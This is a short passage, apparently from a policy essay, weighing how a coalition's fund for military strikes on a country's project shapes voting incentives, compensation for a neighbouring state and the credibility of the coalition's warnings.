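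On these figures, the objection holds for a fund that covers only the direct cost. Such a fund makes an attack cheap for nearly everyone who votes on it and leaves most of the damage with the country that probably voted against it. Compensation has the opposite effect, because the majority pays for the damage when it makes a mistake. All three thresholds are too low, though, because the example leaves out deaths in the target country and the chance that the fighting spreads.

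A well-financed coalition might also have to attack less often. If the neighbour knows it will receive compensation, the target government gains less by threatening the neighbour, and the coalition's warning becomes easier to believe. But a government that believed the warning might hide its project or protect it more heavily instead of stopping, and then the coalition would know less about the project than before.
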